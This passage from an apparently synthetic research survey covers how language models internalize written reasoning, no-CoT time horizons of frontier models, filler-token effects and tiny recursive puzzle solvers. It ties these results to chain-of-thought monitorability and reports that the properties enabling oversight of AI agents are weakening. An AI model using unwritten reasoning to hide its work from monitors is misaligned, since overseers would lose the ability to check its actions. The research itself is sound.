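Deleting steps from the end of the solution worked much worse than deleting them from the start. The first steps depend only on the question, so the model can spread that work over all the input positions. The last steps depend on earlier ones, and Deng and colleagues suspect that there are too few positions between those earlier steps and the answer to compute the last ones.

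Training was also fragile, because each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict. The researchers reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after every deletion. About 2% of the time they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, which prepared the model for the next stage. Even so, accuracy on seven-digit products once fell to zero before recovering. When they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of eight, accuracy never recovered. Of two runs on nine-digit products that differed only in their random starting conditions, one succeeded and the other failed.

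The table shows the 12-layer GPT-2's accuracy at multiplying two numbers of equal length. The last row gives the typical length of the written steps.

| Training method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, emulator and student | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
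| Written steps kept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens in the written steps | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |

When multiplying two nine-digit numbers, the internalized model was about 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out its steps. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved none of these problems, even when it saw five examples and wrote out its work. The internalized model still wrote its answer one digit at a time, so an 18-digit product took 18 forward passes.

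With eleven-digit numbers, the model could not absorb all the steps, but a version that had absorbed some of them scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that language models could answer accurately from fragments of their written reasoning.

Results on GSM8K were less impressive:

| Model | Answers only | Teacher, emulator and student | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
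|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% |

Stepwise internalization closed about 60% of the gap between direct answers and written steps for the smallest model, 43% for Mistral and only 7% for Phi-3, so a larger model does not necessarily close more of the gap. Mistral scored 51%, compared with 44% for GPT-4 answering directly, but Mistral had trained on about 378,000 problems, while GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt. CODI, which keeps six vectors at run time, later did better with GPT-2, and newer models have improved at answering directly without any such training.

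### Turning slow procedures into quick answers

Models can also internalize other procedures that make them write before they answer. Psychologists call quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. System 2 distillation trains a model to directly give the answer it would reach by a slow procedure.

In 2024, researchers tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model first applied the slow procedure to questions that came without answers. The researchers kept a final answer only if it was consistent, for example if most of eight attempts agreed. They then discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model to give the answers directly.

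One slow procedure makes the model rephrase a question before answering it. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, rephrasing raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5%. A model distilled from the resulting answers, with inconsistent ones filtered out, reached 98.0%. Without the filter, the distilled model still reached 87.5%, so filtering explains only part of the gain. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model distilled from filtered answers scored 75.7%, compared with 77.2% for rephrasing and 56.1% for answering directly.

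The method also worked for a procedure that rewrites questions to remove misleading opinions, and for one that compares two chatbot replies by listing criteria, scoring each reply on every criterion and averaging the scores. The model distilled from the comparison procedure wrote only four tokens and agreed with human raters more often than the full procedure did.

Distilling chain of thought failed on GSM8K, and the model did poorly however the researchers sampled its answers. This is probably partly because of the task. A model can score several criteria in parallel, but in a word problem it often needs one result before it can work out the next. The training was also much harsher than stepwise internalization, since it removed all the steps at once and used only 7,461 questions, and just 57% of the target answers were correct. Stepwise internalization made some progress on the same benchmark,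 so this failure does not show that a model can't internalize the reasoning for word problems.

### Where the partial products went

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied what internalization does inside a network. They used the smallest transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through stepwise internalization, which had two layers with four attention heads each. It solved every test problem. When trained on answers alone, the same network solved about 1%, as did a network with 12 layers.

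Each digit of a product depends on a running sum. If *a*_i and *b*_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the lowest, the sum for digit *k* is

*ĉ*_k = Σ *a*_i *b*_j, over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from digit *k* − 1.

The last digit of *ĉ*_k goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the first sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which puts 0 in the answer and carries 1. The third, including the carry, is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With longer numbers, the middle digits of the answer are hard to compute. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right uses four partial products and a carry that depends on six others.

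The internalized network stored information about the partial products at different positions in the text. In the first layer, each attention head at each position attended to one digit from each number and combined them. To produce each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attended to the positions storing the products that digit depends on. The third digit, for example, depends on *a*_2*b*_0, *a*_1*b*_1 and *a*_0*b*_2. The network stored the first of these at the position of *b*_0 and the other two at the position of *b*_2.

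In 2023, Deng and colleagues pictured reasoning as moving from a sequence of words into a stack of layers. In this network, most of it instead moved to positions in the sequence that the question already occupied. The network also used some of the answer digits it had already written as storage, so writing out the answer still provided useful memory.

Two tests supported this account. Changing one input digit affected the answer digits that depended on it, and a simple linear formula could recover the running sum from the second layer far more accurately than it could in the network trained only on answers. Bai and colleagues did not test whether editing the stored products changed the answer accordingly, which would have been stronger evidence.

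With ordinary training, the model learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit almost at once, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, even though they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues conclude that the weights were stuck in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments cannot improve. A likely reason is that the two layers have to change together, since the second layer can only read products that the first has stored, and storing them doesn't help until the second layer reads them.

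To test the diagnosis, the researchers trained the small network on answers alone but also made two heads in the second layer predict the running sum. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing a written solution. The network still needed training on an intermediate result, and the researchers had to know the algorithm to choose which one.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. If the partial products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only nearby cells, and a 321-parameter network that repeats a local operation can multiply. This is a good argument that multiplication is not inherently hard for neural networks. But by choosing the grid, the designer supplies much of the structure that a language model gets from written steps.

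### The cost on unfamiliar inputs

Multiplication has a fixed layout, and tests usually draw on the same kind of numbers as training. Tsilivis and colleagues used a simple counter to test internalized models on inputs that differed from their training data. The model reads up to 25 numbers and must give their running total, counting again from zero each time the total reaches *n*. With *n* = 3 and a starting value of 0, the inputs 2, 2 and 1 lead to the values 2, 1 and 2. A device like this, which moves from one state to the next according to its input, is called a semiautomaton.

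The experiments used four-layer transformers with 30 random starting points for each setting, and a run counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Training on the final value alone failed. Training on every intermediate value worked well on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Stepwise internalization often produced models that answered directly and were nearly always right on inputs like those in training, but each run either succeeded or did no better than chance. In one comparison, deleting values from the beginning worked about a third of the time, and deleting them from the end never worked.

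For the unfamiliar inputs, the researchers chose larger numbers more often. Accuracy on these inputs fell as they removed more written values, even in runs that stayed accurate on familiar inputs. By the researchers' strict definition, these models had not internalized the procedure, because they no longer matched it on every input. The models still met a looser definition, which compares average error on one kind of input.

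Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from having to count over many numbers at once. With *n* = 3, a model that writes its steps only adds two numbers from 0 to 2 at a time, and all nine combinations appear constantly in training. A model that answers directly may instead add all 25 numbers and then work out the remainder. These totals average 25 in training. In the test with larger numbers they average 40, a total that fewer than one training sequence in a thousand would reach, so such a model would have had almost no practice with totals that large.

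The networks also did not need a separate layer for each step. When the total number of parameters stayed about the same, four wide layers internalized 25 steps more reliably than ten narrower ones, and 25 layers did worst. Even a single layer sometimes sufficed. Because counting can be done in parallel, a network may internalize a different procedure from the one it was trained to write out.

Counters with a prime *n* were harder to internalize. For example, 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can split a counter into smaller ones. Counting to 15 amounts to counting to 3 and to 5 at the same time, which takes a narrower network than counting to 13. This can't explain why 16 was easier than 13, because 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split this way.

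Direct answers can also rely on a shortcut when nobody has trained written steps into the model. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to answer chains of additions and subtractions with up to five steps. When the equations always came in order, the model was right every time and solved nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Swapping internal states between runs showed that it worked through the steps in sequence. When the equations were shuffled during training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

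The model trained on shuffled equations had learned to add or subtract each number according to the sign in front of it. For *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3 and *c* = 4 + *b*, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. This method fails if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a*, because subtracting *a* flips the sign of every number in it. On five-step problems, the model got at least 90% right when no equation subtracted a variable, but no more than 20% when one did. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, showed the same weakness when it had to answer directly. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable.

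### Needed for training, absent at run time

A model that has internalized written steps can end up with weights that solve a problem ordinary training would not have taught it. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a problem called hidden parity. The model receives a row of bits and must determine whether an odd number of certain bits are ones, without knowing which bits count. If 12 out of 25 bits count, there are about 5.2 million possible sets. A model that has found 11 of the 12 still does no better than guessing, so training gets almost no signal of progress. The problem is provably hard for a broad class of learning methods that includes most uses of gradient descent.

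Written steps make this parity problem easy. The first step gives the value of one relevant bit, the second says whether an odd number of the first two are ones, and so on, so each step has to reveal only one new bit. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that first learns to write all the steps and then drops them one by one. At each stage, it reads one more relevant bit directly from the input. At the end it solves the problem in one pass for every possible input, after a training time that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The network stayed accurate on unfamiliar inputs because its odd-or-even rule was built in, whereas the counting networks had to learn the equivalent rule.

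The intermediate results do not have to be text. In another experiment, the researchers gave an ordinary feed-forward network partial answers as extra inputs, then replaced them one at a time with random noise. The network learned a hidden parity task in which 12 of 25 input bits determined the answer, even though 10% of the training answers were wrong. Without the partial answers, it learned nothing useful. A short program can generate partial answers for arithmetic, but for many open-ended tasks the best record of intermediate steps is what people have written.

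Gradually deleting the steps may not be essential either. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on a random mixture of long, short and empty chains of thought, with a token that told the model how long its output should be. The same model learned both to answer directly and to write all its steps, and it did better on unfamiliar inputs when it wrote them. Keeping the written mode limits the damage because the model can still write out its steps when answering directly fails.

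### How far the method reaches

A model that answers directly still has a fixed number of layers, so the theorem by He and colleagues about long serial problems applies here too. In nine-digit multiplication, 12 layers could replace 246 written tokens because most of those tokens record products that a network can compute in parallel, and writing the answer gives it further passes. Counting also splits into parallel parts. When each step of a problem depends on the last and no shortcut exists, a network should be able to internalize far fewer steps.

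Multiplication and counting are also narrow tasks because they follow one fixed procedure, so the model never has to compare alternatives or abandon a bad plan. The map experiment by Xu and colleagues involves choosing a road, but the model still managed only short routes. None of these experiments shows a model internalizing a long written search with false starts and corrections, which is how current reasoning models plan.

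The amount of training required would be a serious obstacle to trying this on much longer solutions. At eight tokens per pass through the data, removing the 246 written tokens of a nine-digit multiplication takes about 31 passes. Removing the roughly 5,470 tokens of the written solutions in the *Latent-GRPO* comparison would take almost 700 passes at the same rate, with a risk of collapse at every deletion.

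## What frontier models solve without writing anything

Internalization takes special training, but researchers can also test a leading commercial model as it is by making it answer immediately. Its performance under this condition is called no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) performance. Interest in measuring this grew as models improved. Hagendorff and Fabi's *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 4,000 questions to test the inferential "leaps" that models make between one token and the next. Researchers can rank models by their accuracy on such a benchmark, but accuracy does not show how much reasoning a correct answer required.

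### Difficulty in human minutes

A time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by stating how long a person would need for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the method for models that can write as much as they like. Researchers record the human time for each problem, let the model try it, and fit a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*).

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *p* the model's success rate, *s* the steepness of the curve and *h* the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If *h* is 3 minutes and *s* is 0.5, for example, the model solves two thirds of the problems that take a person 45 seconds and a third of those that take 12 minutes.

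*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, applied this to models that were not allowed to write out any reasoning. The study, led from Redwood Research, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and strategic reasoning. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before answering.

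The human times are for people working with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no help from a language model. Some benchmarks came with such times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, estimate the times after showing it human examples. As a check, they also measured difficulty without people, by having o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, attempt each question eight times and counting the tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought.

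Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. This horizon had doubled every 373 days across frontier models since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Measured in tokens, it had doubled every 437 days. The trend held when Ward and colleagues left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times.

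Models allowed to write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast as models answering without writing. METR's researchers found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. At these rates, the horizon grows about sixteenfold in two years with writing and about fourfold without. Transformer reported that the best systems went from 40-minute tasks to tasks of over two hours between January and August 2025. The two measures use different tasks, and a model working on software can also run its code and read the errors, so writing does not account for the whole difference.

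Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The timing fits *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the first results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release.

### GPT-6 Astra and a test that ran out

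Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeded that when OpenAI released it in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the same benchmarks, using a prompt to answer from "immediate-recall mode" without planning or checking. Astra used no reasoning tokens and scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

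Astra's high scores made its horizon hard to estimate, because fitting the curve requires problems that the model fails. On the short-answer benchmarks the curve was nearly flat, and it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an upper limit far beyond any task in the suite. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

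A reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict failure on the longer tasks, so the assumption needed other evidence. The researchers answered that Astra already failed many puzzles that take people a few minutes. That is a reasonable defence of zero scores on 32-hour tasks, but the estimate still depends on the number of imaginary benchmarks. With three instead of ten, it was about 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

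The 80% horizon, the task length at which Astra succeeds four times out of five, is much less sensitive to the assumption. It was one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them. Astra can sometimes do long tasks without writing, but it is reliable only on short ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon at 30 minutes based on mathematics alone, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. After the institute's pre-release review, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Astra could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to the technology news site The Stack. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute found that many of the properties that make it possible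 to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

All these estimates could be too high if Astra's training data included some of the test material (contamination). But contamination would have to be extensive to explain the whole increase, because Astra improved on 29 of the 37 benchmarks. Ward and colleagues also keep their datasets private to prevent it.

### Better pretraining, better silent answers

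OpenAI reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought closely tracks improvements in pretraining, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. The paper measures pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

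The link makes sense because pretraining rewards answering without a chain of thought. To predict the number that follows an equals sign in a web page, the model has to compute it in the forward passes up to that point. Reinforcement learning with a chain of thought lets the model write the calculation out first, so there is less pressure to do much of it in a single pass.

OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. If pretraining drives no-CoT ability, OpenAI's models should have gained little of it from 2023 to 2025 and a lot in 2026. A single doubling time for 2019 to 2026 could hide such a pause, and Astra's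 jump past the projection is what one would expect after it.

However, the perplexity figures are not fully comparable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, which affects perplexity, and Mowshowitz says the company had little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed more than pretraining. Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, so we can't use its results alone to separate the effect of lower perplexity from that of a deeper network.

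### Counting to 300 before answering

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler text in the prompt, but newer commercial models do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had to answer about 900 easy contest problems immediately. It solved 45% of them with no filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to improve measurably, and it did so when the prompt repeated the problem.

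Repeating the problem also raised Opus 4.5 to 51%, and weaker models usually gained more from repetition than from filler. One likely reason is that a model can attend only to earlier text, so on the first reading it processes the early sentences of a problem before it has reached the question. On the second reading, it can use the question to pick out the relevant details. Filler gives the model extra positions to compute in, but no useful text.

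Extra text might also act as a hint that the question is difficult and deserves care. But Opus 4.5 did about as well as before when the prompt described the numbers as distractors that would help the model forget the problem, so the positions the filler added evidently mattered more than the description. Performance rose smoothly as the filler grew, though very long filler often made it worse.

The benefit was modest, at about 0.4 of a doubling in the time horizon, or about 1.3 times the length. At the rate that Ward and colleagues measured, that is roughly five months of progress. Astra gained more. On the same suite, 500 filler numbers raised its score on contest mathematics from 77% to about 89%, and 1,000 numbers did no better. Filler added only 3 or 4 points on graduate-level science questions, and ten filler numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a numerical test of strategic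 reasoning.

### Depth, room or recall

A model may get better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning because it can carry out, in one pass, more steps that each depend on the last. It may instead do more independent work in parallel and hold more partial results. Or it may recognise the problem, or a pattern in similar problems, and need little calculation.

Time horizons do not distinguish steps that must be done in sequence from steps that can be done in parallel. Ten unrelated sums take a person ten times as long as one, but a network can do all ten in the same few layers. Counting the tokens o3-mini writes has the same weakness, because it writes even unrelated steps one after another. A horizon of 15 minutes therefore does not mean that the model performed 15 minutes' worth of successive steps.

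In an ordinary transformer, filler adds positions but no serial depth, so it separates the first two explanations fairly well. Opus 4.5 must have used the extra positions for parallel work or storage, even on word problems that look sequential. Much of the gain may have come from arithmetic, which has many parts that a network can compute at once. Astra's gain is harder to interpret because, if a looped model shares cached results between loops, a row of filler can also lengthen the serial chain.

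Look-up chains are the best test of depth in the suite, because each look-up needs the result of the one before. On chains of up to ten look-ups, GPT-5.5 got 63% right and Astra got all of them right. This is strong evidence that Astra computes dependent steps internally, but it does not show how many, because a network that joins short paths into longer ones can cover ten links in four rounds.

Other scores also suggest that Astra gained depth and not just knowledge. It improved by 37 to 64 points on all five abstract-reasoning benchmarks, which include the look-up chains and ARC-AGI, a set of pattern puzzles. It improved by only 8 or 9 points on questions from A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Better recall of facts should have raised those scores too, although GPT-5.5 already scored 69% to 81% on the exams, which left less room for improvement.

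Models can score very high on well-known tests by recalling answers. Answering immediately, Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of problems from past AIME papers, past papers from the AMC (an easier American contest), and MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Its success rate did not vary with difficulty. A model that calculates should do worse as problems get longer, so this suggests that it had memorised answers. On the less familiar contest problems in the filler experiment, its success rate fell steadily with difficulty. The same check would help show whether the institute's problems are contaminated, since contamination should make success depend less on difficulty.

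A model can also answer a new problem correctly without doing the intended calculation. LatentMathBench, a small independent test of unwritten mathematics, found that some of the models' correct answers came from statistical tricks, and redesigned versions followed. The problem isn't limited to this test, since Lin and colleagues had also found models using a shortcut on arithmetic. Keeping a dataset private prevents models from memorising its answers but does not prevent such shortcuts.

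The correlation with pretraining is consistent with all three explanations. A model that predicts text better has probably stored more facts and patterns, and may also have learned better internal procedures, since either would lower its perplexity.

### How much of this is planning

Most of the suite, including the contest mathematics, does not test planning, but some of the puzzles come closer. The Tower of London, a standard psychological test of planning, asks people to rearrange coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. In chess, how good a move is depends on the opponent's replies. The suite also includes sudoku and KenKen, a similar puzzle in which the numbers in each group of cells must combine to give a stated result.

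The table compares the two models on these tasks. Its last column gives Astra's 50% time horizon for each task alone.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up chains | 63% | 100% | too easy to measure |
| Contest mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
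| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra's horizon is far shorter on the puzzles than on mathematics. The figure of 15 to 40 minutes therefore combines many kinds of task and does not measure how long a plan Astra can make without writing. For example, Astra follows look-up chains of ten links without a mistake, but it gained only 6 points on sudoku, where it has to rule out alternatives. Evidently, a model that can follow a long chain may still be unable to search.

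Astra solved more than twice as many chess puzzles as GPT-5.5, which looks more like planning. But chess puzzles reuse familiar tactical patterns, and strong players often see the right move before calculating what follows. A model that has read a great many games could do the same. This objection applies less to the Tower of London, where Astra improved from 37% to 70%. Astra's 17-second horizon suggests that it can look a few moves ahead, consistent with the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed on Xu and colleagues' maps.

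Ward and colleagues are similarly cautious about longer plans, and think three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough to choose among several visible options but probably not for complex long-term reasoning. An agent that works for hours could make many such choices in succession, with the result of each action in its context before it chooses the next. This record of actions and results would then take the place of written reasoning.

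These benchmarks are also limited because a one-token answer can hold a move or a number but not a whole plan. A correct first move could come from a complete solution, a partial search or a good guess. Asking the model to list all its moves would not show which, because it could work out the later moves as it wrote.

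## Planners trained without any language

GPT-6 Astra can answer without writing out its reasoning, but it learned from an enormous amount of text. A stricter test of whether planning needs language is to train a system without any. Game-playing programs passed that test years ago, and in 2025 some very small networks learned to solve hard puzzles without any text in their training data.

### Search in games and learned models

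AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the rules to simulate many continuations, concentrating on moves the network rates highly, and then usually plays the one it explored most. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the game's result, so later searches start from better estimates.

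AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to simulate it. Its successor MuZero instead learns a model of the game and runs the same kind of search inside it (Lu, Wei et al., 2026, *Looped World Models*). It mastered board games and Atari video games this way. MuZero predicts only the reward, the promising moves and how well the game is going, not what the next screen will look like. The Dreamer programs also learn a compressed model of their environment, but they use it mainly to learn how to act by practising on imagined sequences of events. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings.

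A machine can therefore plan without words if it has a simulator, or enough experience to learn one, and a score to maximise. But in AlphaZero and MuZero, people designed the search and the network only guides it. The puzzle solvers of 2025 have no built-in search procedure, so their networks have to learn one.

### Revising a draft

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters, called HRM, that takes in a whole puzzle grid and outputs a whole solved grid. HRM contains two four-layer transformers, each with its own hidden state. The fast one updates its state twice, and then the slow one updates once, using the fast one's result. Each round runs this cycle twice, for six network calls or 24 layers of processing, and then converts the slow state into a complete draft of the answer. HRM runs up to 16 rounds, or 384 layers in total.

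After every round, the training program compares the draft with the correct grid, adjusts the weights, and passes the hidden states to the next round as fixed numbers. No training signal travels back into earlier rounds, which saves a great deal of memory. Each round therefore learns the same task of starting from whatever state it receives and getting closer to the solution. Most looped language models instead learn by predicting the next token of text.

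Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network of two layers and keeps two things, a draft answer *y* and a hidden state *z* that serves as working notes. With *x* as the puzzle, it computes

*z* ← *f*(*x* + *y* + *z*), six times, then *y* ← *f*(*y* + *z*), once.

The same network *f* does both jobs, and its input indicates which one to do, because the puzzle is included only when *f* updates the notes. TRM repeats the sequence three times per round, which gives 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers, and again runs up to 16 rounds. On Sudoku, this design scored 87.4%, compared with 71.9% for a version that kept only one state and 77.6% for one that split the notes into six parts.

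HRM sends the training signal back through only the last two network calls of each round. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that the state had settled by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it had not. TRM sends the signal through a full sequence of seven calls. With HRM's shortcut, TRM would have scored 56.5% on Sudoku.

The two models learned Sudoku from 1,000 extremely hard puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules. A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack about 22 times on average for each of these puzzles, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade ones. The models learned mazes from 1,000 grids of 30 by 30 cells, each with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. In ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second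 and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder edition.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

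HRM's paper also reports nearly perfect Sudoku accuracy with 3.8 million training puzzles, but with 1,000 the accuracy is 55%.

The language models in the original comparisons date from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on these Sudokus and mazes and 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, while Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, already reached 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison shows how much a tiny network can learn from little data, but not how it would perform against current models.

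### What the rounds contribute

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then examined which of its components mattered. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the fast and slow modules in the same training procedure, it scored within about five points of HRM. So the two-speed hierarchy, which Wang and colleagues had modelled on the brain, contributes little.

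Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), at MIT, found the same on Sudoku in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They replaced HRM's two modules with a single eight-layer one, which performed about as well and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also point out that HRM's training method is close to that of image generators known as diffusion models, which learn to turn a noisy picture into a clean one without tracking the whole chain of steps. HRM starts from its own unfinished state instead of a noisy picture.

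Repeated revision matters much more than the hierarchy. In ARC Prize's tests, training with two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and training with eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but using only one at test time beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points. The Attractor Models of Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad behaved similarly when they learned to work without their refining loop.

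The same pattern appears in TRM. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, read out a released version's answers after each recursion step. The model scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the last. Wang and colleagues had noted that extra computation barely helps on ARC, since most solutions need only a few transformations.

The rounds help most at run time on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four other networks trained on the same puzzles. The recurrent networks that revised their state removed errors steadily over 16 rounds. The two networks that did not revise their state, a one-pass transformer and an older type of recurrent network, stayed at more than 30 wrong cells out of 81. A plain looped transformer solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. On mazes, by contrast,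 HRM had found most of the route after the first round.

The second state also has a simpler role than the hierarchy suggests. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, describe a later model from Poggio's group that keeps one state and adds its starting value back in at every step. It matches TRM on Sudoku but performs much worse if the starting value is left out. Without that value, a network that revises its state many times can drift away from the problem.

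### Puzzle identifiers and augmented data

In HRM, every ARC puzzle has an identifier, which the network converts into a learned vector. Training on the puzzle's example pairs ties that vector to the right transformation. At test time the network receives only the new grid and the identifier, not the example pairs. The training data therefore includes the example pairs for the test puzzles, but not their answers.

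ARC Prize retrained HRM on only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, and its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its performance therefore comes from fitting its weights to the test puzzles, with limited transfer from the others. HRM has to be trained again to solve a new puzzle.

Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero when they replaced the identifier with a blank or random one, although the grids and weights stayed the same. They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure, but they did not look inside the network to check.

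According to ARC Prize, Wang and colleagues replied that they had tried giving the network the example pairs as input. They found that this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did much better on the small official one. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. If it holds, the identifier compensates for scarce data and is not a necessary part of the design.

Altered copies of the puzzles, with colours swapped or grids rotated, also account for part of the scores. HRM's developers made 1,000 copies of each puzzle, but ARC Prize got nearly the same result with 300 and came within 4% of the best score with 30. At test time, both models solve many altered copies and vote on the answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that voting raised TRM's score from 29.25% for a single attempt to 40%. ARC Prize found that voting over fewer copies lowered HRM's score only slightly if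 it had trained on enough of them.

### Refinement or guesswork

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers as it worked. On Sudoku, it seemed to follow one line of reasoning, hit a contradiction and back up. On mazes, it seemed to try several routes at once and then drop the blocked ones. This would be planning in the full sense, but the evidence comes from inspecting intermediate answers.

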